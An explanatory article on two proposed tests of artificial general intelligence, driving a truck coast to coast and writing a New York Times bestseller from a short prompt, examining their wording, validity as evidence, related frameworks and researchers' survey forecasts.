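# Driving a truck across America and writing a bestseller as tests of artificial general intelligence

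## The two tests and their wording

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies, and some think a machine has already crossed it, so people have long looked for practical tests with tasks concrete enough for an outsider to see whether a machine has done them. In 2022, a writer called Yitz on the discussion site LessWrong included two such tests in a longer list. To pass "Truck AGI", a system must drive a truck across the United States. To pass "Book AGI", it must turn a prompt (the instruction a user types) of one paragraph or less into a New York Times bestseller.

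The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes as able to do only a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. A specialised system is narrow because its developers built and trained it for one kind of task, such as driving on mapped highways. A general-purpose model is a single AI model that people use for many unrelated tasks. The familiar examples are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and reply in text. Combining specialised systems would not obviously produce AGI. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it might have no way to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

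There has never been much agreement on what AGI means. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the research field from Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2006 book of the same title, and notes that the early participants had no common definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *AGI* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and trucking is economically valuable work. METR prefers to reserve the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, so a machine could meet its definition without being able to drive. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, who may not have a trucking licence and has almost certainly not written a bestseller.

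Yitz's tests also have predecessors. In Turing's 1950 imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. MIRI's essay adds three more tests. In the coffee test, a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee. In the robot college student test, a robot enrols, takes classes and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires AI programs to become able to do economically important jobs. In January 2026, Ng proposed a revised Turing test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*.

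### How the list came about

Yitz's post, *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, opens with a conversation between Yitz and Viliam Lisý, a professor, at EAGx Prague, an effective altruism conference. Yitz admits to having forgotten how the conversation really went and to having made up most of the details. In the post's version, Yitz first claims that PaLM, then a new Google language model, already has general intelligence, but drops the claim at once and asks for a test instead. Failing the test should make it at least likely that a system is not an AGI, and passing it should force a sceptic to concede that it is.

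The professor would count an AI as general if it could replace more than half of all the jobs humans can do. He reasons that an average human can do an average number of jobs after some training, and that a general AI should be no different. Yitz objects that nobody who has ever lived could do half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the average worker, so the test would identify a superintelligence but miss a machine with the abilities of one ordinary person. One reader of the post disagreed, expecting to manage more than half of human jobs with about three weeks of training, given a command of all languages, because so many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly workers. Another replied that this may well be true if jobs are weighted by the number of people who hold them, but probably isn't if each distinct occupation counts once. Yitz's objection seems to hold only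 under the second way of counting.

The two speakers finish without finding a "minimum viable AGI" test, one that would admit as many real AGIs as possible and no impostors. Yitz thinks this matters because two people might expect exactly the same things of the next few years and still give opposite answers about when AGI will arrive. Some people hold that AGI will never exist, while others held in 2022 that Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, was already an AGI. Yitz proposed "standardized, testable definitions", each with its own label, which a trustworthy AI researcher would ideally publish in a journal so that others could cite them. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other people still put it a decade or more away.

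The list has 18 entries, from "Nano AGI", which need only beat chance on a multiple-choice test it was not trained on, to "Impossible AGI", for which nothing ever qualifies. Yitz presented it as a very rough draft and complained in the same post that most humans would fail most of the tests. Truck AGI, the eighth entry, must "successfully drive a truck" across America, starting on the East Coast and finishing on the West Coast. Book AGI, the ninth, must turn a "one-paragraph-or-less prompt" into a book of at least 200 pages that gets onto "the New York Times Bestseller list".

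Both entries have the footnote "Adapted from", followed by a link to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Yitz changed both items, on the whole making the truck test easier and the book test harder. The survey's book item was a "novel or short story good enough to make it to" the bestseller list. Yitz's book must actually make the list, be long and come from a short prompt, but it need not be fiction. For trucks, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a human. Yitz asks for one trip, at any cost.

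### What counts as driving a truck across America

One reader of the post remarked that many of the definitions were not quite ready to use as tests, and the truck entry shows why, beginning with its verb. In February 2018 the self-driving truck company Embark announced a coast-to-coast trip of 2,400 miles along Interstate 10. FleetOwner's *Embark completes automated coast-to-coast truck trip* (2018) reports that a driver sat at the wheel the whole time. The following year Plus.ai sent a refrigerated trailer of perishable goods 2,800 miles from Tulare, California, to Quakertown, Pennsylvania, in less than three days. Safe Car News described that truck as driving "primarily" in autonomous mode with a safety driver aboard, meaning a person at the controls who watches the road and can take over from the automated system. If that person never has to act, the system has literally driven the truck,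 though with someone ready to catch its mistakes. If the person takes the wheel for ten minutes of roadworks, the system has driven only most of the way across America, which is less than Yitz's sentence requires.

Remote help raises the same difficulty. An employee who steers the truck over a video link is driving it, but one who tells the system whether a lane between traffic cones is open is more like a dispatcher whom a human trucker might phone. It seems fair to rule out remote steering on any reading of the test and to allow that kind of advice on a generous one.

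Both trips ran from west to east, the reverse of Yitz's direction, but that hardly affects the difficulty. It may matter more that Tulare and Quakertown both lie inland. A company that chooses its own endpoints can drive in good weather between two depots beside interstate ramps and avoid the streets around a port. It can also map the road beforehand. MIRI counted this among the "cheats" behind Google's driverless car, whose builders had mapped roads, ramps and parking lots with high precision. Embark said it had made its crossing without high-resolution maps, and offered the trip as an answer to critics who thought the mapping of long routes would hold self-driving trucks back. Human drivers use maps too, but a system that can drive only where a survey vehicle has already been has a narrower skill than "drive a truck" suggests.

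The rest of the wording leaves several things open. Americans also call a pickup a truck, but a heavy freight truck is the natural reading because the footnote leads back to truck driving as an occupation. Yitz mentions neither a trailer nor a load. A truck on such a journey will normally need fuel, and it may have to stop at weigh stations, satisfy an inspector or get a burst tyre changed. These tasks are part of a trucker's job, even though they aren't literally driving. Human truckers get help with some of them, so it would be unreasonable to insist that the machine hold the fuel nozzle. It would be reasonable to insist that it find help where a human driver would, with no crew from the developer following behind. A system that arrived once after nine failures might meet the wording of "successfully", but few people would trust it with their own truck.

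### What counts as writing a bestseller

Yitz limits the prompt so that the machine has to do the writing, but developers could get around this in several ways. A program can take the user's paragraph and then send the model hundreds of further instructions, some written by its engineers, such as to draft an outline, end each chapter on a reversal, or keep the sentences short. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as one novelist's complete works. The user's paragraph is then only a small part of the human guidance. People can also steer the result afterwards, by generating fifty drafts and picking one, or by editing. Human bestselling authors have editors too, so a ban on editing would hold the machine to a standard that published novelists do not meet, but unlimited editing would let an editor write half the book.

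The length requirement is easier to settle. At 250 to 300 words a page, a common rule of thumb, 200 pages is 50,000 to 60,000 words.

"The New York Times Bestseller list" could refer to any of several lists. The newspaper compiles 11 weekly lists and five monthly ones, according to ArtsJournal's *How Do The New York Times Bestseller Lists Actually Work?*, so that a picture book, for instance, does not have to compete with a cookbook. HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List* reports that the monthly lists include audio books, graphic books and mass-market paperbacks. The rules also change. Until 2017 the Times did not track e-books sold by only one vendor, which in effect excluded titles from Amazon's own publishing arm (Publishers Lunch, 2017). A machine's book could therefore fail the test one year and be eligible the next with the same sales.

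A place on a bestseller list depends on sales, and people buy books for reasons unrelated to the prose. A celebrity's name on the cover would sell copies, and so might the novelty of a sticker announcing the first bestseller by a machine. Somebody also has to design, publish and promote the book, and Yitz doesn't say who. The clearest abuse is for a developer to buy its own book in bulk, which should fail the test however the wording is interpreted. The Times wants its lists to reflect "organic demand", its representative told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*.

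If the publisher instead says nothing about the machine, readers judge the book as they would any other. That makes the test cleaner, but it also makes it harder to prove that a machine wrote the book. In the summer of 2026 the Atlantic wrote that "Daggermouth", a dystopian romance that had topped bestseller lists, bore the hallmarks of AI use. Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* reports that the author denies it, and that Simon & Schuster stands behind her and considers detection software too error-prone to settle the matter. Even a confession would not show how long the prompt was. A convincing pass needs a record of the prompt and the raw output, deposited with a neutral party before publication. It also needs a willing publisher, because most publishers make writers affirm that their work is "original", which the trade increasingly takes to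 exclude AI text, as The Week's *When bots write books* notes.

The number of attempts matters even more for books than for trucks. Americans self-published about 3.5 million works in 2025, according to The Week. A firm could publish thousands of machine-written novels under invented names and wait for one to become a bestseller. It would then have a bestseller from a short prompt, as Yitz's wording requires, even though its system almost always fails to write one.

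### A lenient and a strict reading

The lenient reading below allows anything consistent with Yitz's wording. The strict reading adds conditions that a sceptic could reasonably demand before giving the machine credit.

| | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Truck: people | A safety driver may watch from the wheel and remote staff may advise; the system does all the highway driving | Nobody drives, supervises or advises, on board or remotely |
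| Truck: route | The developer chooses and maps it, in either direction, from depot to depot | An outsider names a start near the East Coast and a finish near the West Coast; the system has only the maps any driver can buy |
| Truck: stops | The developer's staff handle fuel and inspections | The system gets only the help a human driver could find on the road |
| Truck: attempts | Any number | One trip, announced beforehand |
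| Book: text | Software may add instructions; people may choose among drafts and edit | The paragraph is the only human guidance on plot and style; people correct only spelling and layout |
| Book: list | Any Times list, weekly or monthly | A weekly list for adult fiction or nonfiction |
| Book: selling | A famous name or the machine's authorship may draw buyers | An unknown name, ordinary promotion, and no mention of AI until the book is on the list |
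| Book: attempts | Any number | One book, lodged with a neutral party beforehand |

Both readings allow an observer, a person who rides in the truck but neither drives nor supervises. They also allow any kind of machine. Yitz does not require a general-purpose model, so a system that can only drive may enter for the truck test without attempting the book.

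## What passing would prove in principle

Reaching the West Coast would not by itself make a driving-only system an AGI, but it might still be evidence of general intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an ability such as mathematical reasoning as a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers have to estimate from things they can observe, because it cannot be measured directly as height can. General intelligence is also a construct, and Yitz in effect proposes to estimate it from a truck's journey or a book's sales.

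### Construct validity

A test's construct validity is how far it measures the quality it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. If a benchmark has high construct validity as a measure of intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

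Bean and colleagues also list narrower kinds of validity, and Yitz's tests do well on two of them. They have face validity, because crossing a continent and writing a popular book seem at first sight to take intelligence. They have ecological validity, or relevance to real-world settings, because people pay for freight and books. They do badly on content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important part of what is being measured. A trucker needs good eyes, quick reactions and some planning, but can cross the country without doing algebra or consoling a friend. A novelist needs language, a memory for the plot and some idea of what readers will feel, but never has to react within half a second.

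Another check goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account of construct validity. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If the truck test and the book test both measured general intelligence, systems that did well on one would tend to do well on the other. At present, the most likely entrants are driving software for the truck and language models for the book. Few people would expect either to manage the other's task, which suggests that the tests measure two separate skills.

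A test can also produce false positives, where a system without general intelligence passes, and false negatives, where a system with general intelligence fails. Yitz's "minimum viable AGI" test would have few of either. The truck test seems prone to false positives and the book test to false negatives.

### Why concrete tests appeal

The usual alternative is a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, which has weaknesses that a cross-country drive avoids. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from older benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were already in a model's training data. Reuse also causes subtler problems. Candidates for the AIME, an American mathematics exam, may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers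 that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score does not predict how it would handle larger numbers. Ng adds that when a test set is fixed in advance, AI teams end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly.

A system cannot memorise the answers to a cross-country drive. It will have met similar storms and bad drivers in training, but not the same ones in the same order. The journey is also long, about 40 hours for 2,400 miles at 60 miles an hour, so the system must be very reliable to finish it. If it made one trip-ending mistake every 1,000 miles on average, and the mistakes fell at random, it would get across only about one time in eleven. A 50,000-word book likewise gives a writer many chances to make continuity errors, such as forgetting that a character has died. In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suspect that such complex,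 open-ended tasks have better ecological validity than traditional AI metrics, although they are harder to turn into a benchmark.

A concrete test also helps people who define AGI differently agree on whether a machine has passed. Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI" and think they agree. One means o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. All three could agree that a truck had reached Los Angeles. Toner would rather people named the specific milestone they have in mind, and "a truck drives itself across America" is a good one as long as it isn't labelled AGI.

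A pass-or-fail result contains little information, because a system that fails outside Phoenix gets the same mark as one that never leaves the depot.

### The system that can do nothing else

Even if developers cannot give a machine the answers in advance, they can still build it for the task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by using unlimited training data or building in their own knowledge. The skill then hides how little the system could work out for itself. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differed from that practice.

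The same feat can therefore be evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn it and could presumably learn much else in the same way. A chess program, however, may owe its strength entirely to its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. On this view, we can infer that a truck driver could probably learn to run a kitchen, but we can't infer the same about driving software.

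This seems to some people like changing the standard once a machine has met it. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. He answers that people who make this complaint confuse the intelligence of the researchers who wrote the program with the program itself.

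The specialised-system objection loses some force as the truck test gets harder. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar, well-defined task. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, and Chollet puts a Level 5 (fully automated) self-driving vehicle here. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology. A truck that follows one mapped interstate in good weather may need only local generalisation, while one that an outsider sends from an unannounced start to an unannounced finish needs something closer to broad generalisation. Even this strict reading of the truck test does not require extreme generalisation, which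 is what Chollet means by "general intelligence".

The book test looks harder to pass with a narrow machine, because the obvious candidates, large language models, are already general-purpose. This advantage is limited, because a developer could fine-tune such a model on bestselling romances, add software that plans the chapters, and end up with a system that does little else well.

### Most people would fail too

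The other main objection, which Yitz raises himself, is that most people would fail both tests, yet humans are the standard example of general intelligence. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* traces the problem to the phrase "anything a human can do", which includes whatever Einstein could do, though it sounds like an ordinary standard. People then describe AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because machines fall short of a threshold that almost no human reaches. The essay would reserve "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and would call anything that matches the best humans a superintelligence.

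One commenter reversed the title's claim, saying that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. Most people cannot do the interesting things that humanity does, and for years the writers who worried about AGI had in mind something much more capable than an average person. Todd similarly argues that employers want specialists in the job, so it isn't very interesting that a machine can beat a randomly selected human.

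Another commenter proposed a compromise that seems better than either position, which was to compare the machine with the median human after a month of training. The commenter's reason was that most people do not know the rules of chess, but one would still expect an AGI to play a passable game. The essay's author largely accepted this, but replaced the month with "appropriate training". Under that standard the truck test becomes fairly reasonable, since an ordinary adult could very likely learn to drive a truck across the country. The book test is still unreasonable, because a month of writing lessons would not put the median adult on the New York Times bestseller list, and even ten years would not be enough for most people.

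The objection is also much stronger against a definition than against a piece of evidence. Yitz offered the entries as definitions, each with the words "Qualifies if", and a definition has to classify failures correctly as well as passes. But passing a test can be good evidence of an ability even if failing it is weak evidence against it. A Nobel Prize in physics is a good sign that somebody is clever, even though most clever people don't have one.

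### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a pass should change someone's mind:

P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) ÷ P(pass)

P(AGI) is the probability, before the test, that the system is an AGI. P(pass | AGI) is the probability that an AGI would pass, and P(pass) is the probability that the system passes, whether or not it is an AGI. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers below are illustrative.

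Suppose a sceptic thinks a system has a 10% chance of being an AGI and a 90% chance of being a specialised system. Suppose also that an AGI would pass the truck test 90% of the time and a specialised system 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be AGIs, of which 90 would pass, and 900 would be specialised, of which 540 would pass. AGIs make up 90 of the 630 systems that pass, so a pass raises the sceptic's estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

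If 100 of 1,000 systems are AGIs, 90 of those pass the truck test, and 1% of the 900 specialised systems also pass, then a pass raises the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to about 91%. A pass is strong evidence in this case because specialised systems rarely pass. The test therefore loses value as engineers build better specialised driving systems, and it may have little left by the time companies run driverless trucks as a business. Specialised systems might even drive more reliably than AGIs. If they passed 95% of the time and AGIs still passed 90% of the time, a pass would lower the probability slightly, from 10% to 9.5%.

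Suppose that a book by an AGI has a 1% chance of making the bestseller list and a book by another system has a 0.1% chance. Both figures are low because luck plays a large part in book sales. If the probability that a system is an AGI starts at 10%, a pass raises it to about 53%, while a failure lowers it only to about 9.9%.

| Test (illustrative numbers) | AGI passes | Other system passes | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure |
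|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, when specialised systems drive well | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Truck, when specialised systems drive badly | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| One book | 1% | 0.1% | 53% | 9.9% |
| At least one bestseller from 10 books | 9.6% | 1.0% | 52% | 9.2% |
| At least one bestseller from 1,000 books | almost 100% | 63% | 15% | under 0.01% |

The last two rows assume that each book succeeds or fails independently of the others. Allowing ten attempts hardly weakens a pass as evidence and makes a real AGI almost ten times as likely to pass. Allowing a thousand ruins the test, because most systems, AGI or not, would then succeed at least once. Requiring the firm to publish its full record would help. On these numbers, an AGI should produce about ten bestsellers in a thousand books, so a record of exactly one would be strong evidence against the firm's claim.

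The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%, which is much too high for most trucks. A company that builds software to drive trucks knows that the software does nothing else, so no journey should change its engineers' minds. The calculation is more useful for a general-purpose model, because people are unsure how far its abilities extend.

### How the main frameworks treat driving and writing

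Chollet's position implies that neither test is a good measure of intelligence. Other frameworks are based more on what a system can do than on how it learned, but they also give the tests little weight.

Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill. Many truckers could drive across the country, but few writers ever produce a bestseller, so passing the book test would suggest a higher performance grade than passing the truck test, though one success cannot establish a percentile. Neither pass would raise the generality score much. Morris and colleagues class even a Level 5 self-driving vehicle as "Narrow AI", at one of the top two performance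 levels.

"Levels of AGI" acknowledges some debate over whether a test for AGI should include physical tasks. It argues that the ability to perform them makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, whereas learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for help are. On this view, a system could fail the truck test completely and still be an AGI. The paper also discusses five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. It says that failing some of them may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them would be enough.

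Another of their principles is to judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment involves legal and social obstacles that are not technical. The book test in particular conflicts with this principle. A system can show that it drives well on a closed course or with a person at the wheel, but it cannot have a bestseller until someone publishes and sells the book. A machine that writes superbly would fail if publishers refused machine-written books.

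*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch, on the grounds that they reflect the quality of a machine's actuators and sensors more than its mind. It weights ten cognitive abilities at 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, partly because a system can complete a broader task by using a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and zero for long-term memory storage.

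Those two marks show how far this approach is from Yitz's. Full marks for writing require clear, well-organised prose, which is much easier to produce than a bestseller. And a system with no lasting memory might still produce a bestseller if its developers had it keep notes on the plot, a workaround that the ten separate scores should expose. Driving would use several of the ten abilities, such as visual processing and speed, but a system could score 100% without having steered a vehicle. Todd guesses that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

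Ng's Turing-AGI test addresses the specialised-system objection most directly. A judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional to do on a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Nobody reveals the task beforehand, so developers cannot build a system for it, and the training period lets the machine learn on the job. The test excludes truck driving because all the work is done through the computer. A judge could ask for a book, but would have to assess the manuscript without waiting for sales figures.

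Whether a system counts as AGI can depend entirely on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on graded levels, psychological test batteries or skill acquisition did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and says the method still needs independent testing.

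### What happened to the other tests on the list

Machines have passed or nearly passed several of Yitz's other tests since 2022, so we can see how people reacted. One of these, "Weak Turing AGI", requires a system to pass a ten-minute text conversation with randomly selected Americans as judges. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a similar test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was prompted to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose it 36% of the time without that persona, and chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

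A later replication allowed 15 minutes and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges identified GPT-5 correctly in only 41% of games. The judges were online volunteers rather than a random sample of Americans, but otherwise the result seems to meet the standard for "Weak Turing AGI". It also meets the threshold for "Standard Turing AGI", which Yitz tied to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A program could win silver by fooling half the judges in a three-player game. No program had won silver or gold when the contest ended in 2019.

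Temtsin and colleagues don't accept that a machine has passed. They ran the game with no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an old model by 2026, so the result doesn't show how a current one would do. They also had men pretend to be women, as in Turing's original game, and the judges were right in only 16 of 37 cases. That gives a baseline for Yitz's "OG Turing AGI", a machine that passes as a woman more often than a randomly selected man does.

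Jones and Bergen did not claim that AGI had been achieved either. They call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence, and say no single test of intelligence could be decisive. Their transcripts support the first point. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a player was human. Ng recalls that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the Loebner judges. Morris and colleagues had already written that the test clearly isn't a sufficient criterion for AGI, since language models pass some versions of it.

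The mathematics olympiad is a similar case. Yitz's "IMO AGI" must pass the IMO Grand Challenge, which calls for an AI that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Challenge has its own rules, so a gold-medal score may not formally meet Yitz's definition. Todd mentions in passing that Claude and GPT can already win an olympiad gold, but still answers "no" when asking whether AGI has arrived. "Yitzian AGI" need only match an average human on two tests that were designed for humans and are absent from its training data. GPT-5 comes close to meeting that definition, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but the paper that reports those marks puts it at 57% of the way to AGI.

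Some people say that AGI is here, but they don't usually base the claim on a single test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who made the claim in 2023, based it on the breadth of what language models can do. According to Morris and colleagues' summary of their reasons, the models can discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn new tasks from a few examples.

Passing the truck test would probably get a similar reception. Bayes' rule can justify this reaction, because if a machine passes but is plainly limited in other ways, people learn that systems without general intelligence are more likely to pass than they had thought. But someone determined never to concede would make the same argument. One way to distinguish a justified update from a refusal to concede is to have sceptics write down, before the attempt, how likely they think a specialised system is to succeed.

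### Repaired versions

An obvious fix is to require one system to do both tasks. A developer could get round this by putting separate driving and writing programs behind one interface, much like MIRI's Kludge AI, so the rule must require a single model to do both and forbid engineering it specifically for either task. The developers could connect the model to the cameras and the steering, since a human driver has a windscreen and a steering wheel, but they could not train it on the route or give it a template for a thriller.

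That rule would be hard to enforce. A large language model's training text very likely includes driving manuals and many bestsellers, and an auditor would struggle to decide what counts as special preparation. It is easier to check whether the tasks were kept secret. Chollet wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Yitz's two tasks have been public since 2022. An outside judge could add them to a large pool of similarly difficult tasks, such as driving a bus in a foreign city or writing a cookbook, and draw from the pool on the day of the test.

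The judge could also apply the training allowance from the debate about most humans failing the test. Like a trainee trucker, the model would get the handbook, an instructor and a limited number of hours on the road before driving across the country. The test would then measure how well the system learns as well as how well it drives, which would partly answer Chollet's objection.

The number of attempts needs a limit, but a limit of one book is stricter than necessary. Using the illustrative numbers, ten books announced in advance would be almost as good a test as one. For the truck, the judge could announce a few crossings and publish the result of each.

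If a system without general intelligence had only a 1% chance of crossing the country under these rules, a crossing would raise the sceptic's probability that the system is an AGI from 10% to 91%. If the same system's one book also made the list, the probability would rise to 99%, treating the two results as independent. If the book failed, it would stay just under 91%. But an AGI shouldn't be required to pass both tests, because even with ten books allowed, a real one would do so less than 9% of the time, almost entirely because its books would rarely make the list.

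## Expert surveys, forecasts and bets

In May and June 2016, six years before Yitz's post, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about earlier versions of both tasks. They contacted 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of being able to do a truck driver's job by 2027 and of being able to write a bestseller by 2049.

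Each of these dates is usually called a median, but it is the year in which the respondents' average forecast reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Each person gave three points on a curve, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within fifteen and 90% within forty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. If half the respondents were certain of a machine-written bestseller within ten years and the other half thought it would never happen, this method would give a date ten years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tries taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. This changes the combined forecast a lot, but the author has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

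The bestseller date is also based on answers from only 27 researchers, because Grace and colleagues kept the survey short by giving each participant a random selection of questions.

Researchers from different regions gave unusually similar forecasts for truck driving. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do the job in 10.2 years, compared with 10.6 years for those from North America and 13.2 for those from Europe. By contrast, the Asian and North American forecasts for the automation of all human jobs were 64 years apart.

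### What the researchers had to forecast

Grace and colleagues asked about truck driving as an occupation, along with surgery, retail sales and AI research. In the later surveys, an occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, "better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so truck driving would count once such a machine could be built, even if no haulage company bought one.

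This is a much higher standard than a single crossing. A researcher might have given a late date because of the cost of the sensors, or because reversing into a cramped loading bay is hard, but neither problem would stop a truck from crossing the country once. Anyone who expected machines to do the whole job better than people by 2027 should have expected one to cross the country by then, and probably some years earlier.

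For the book question, researchers estimated when a machine could produce fiction "good enough to make it to" the bestseller list. A short story would be enough, and the machine doesn't have to be better or cheaper than human writers. In the later surveys, a task like this counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone building the system, publishing a book or selling a copy.

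Survey dates are therefore probably too late for the truck test and too early for the book test. The two dates in the 2016 survey were 22 years apart, and the same researchers would probably have expected a longer gap between the truck test and Yitz's book test.

### How the dates moved

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two repeats of the survey with the same wording for both tasks. They had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after widening the invitation from two publication venues to six. The truck forecast moved later than 2027 in both surveys. The bestseller forecast moved earlier. In 2023, writing a bestseller was among the 33 of 39 tasks that researchers gave at least an even chance within ten years, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* puts the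 date before 2030.

The table gives the year when the combined forecast reached 50%. The truck and book dates after 2016 are approximate, and the 2022 date for the book is estimated from the size of the later change.

| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change, 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 2027 | After 2027 | Apparently the 2030s | At least three years later |
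| Bestselling fiction | 2049 | Roughly the mid-2030s | Around 2030 | About 20 years earlier |
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 22 years earlier |

In 2016 researchers expected AI to be able to drive a truck two decades before it could write a bestseller, but in 2023 they apparently expected the bestseller first.

Most of the evidence for the change between 2022 and 2023 comes from comparing trimmed means, which are averages taken after discarding the most extreme answers. On this measure the bestseller forecast fell by 6.1 years (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7), the largest drop among the 32 tasks in both surveys. The truck forecast changed by 0.14 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The wider invitation in 2023 does not seem to explain the bestseller drop, because forecasts from researchers at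 the two original conferences and at the added venues differed by less than half a year on either task.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys. Researchers had seen a machine write fluent prose, but they had not seen a comparable demonstration by a self-driving truck.

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date for every task moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. The date for every occupation was 2098, 18 years earlier than in 2023. It would be unwise to move the truck and book forecasts earlier by similar amounts. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier while the truck forecast barely changed,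 so optimism about AI in general evidently doesn't carry over to driving.

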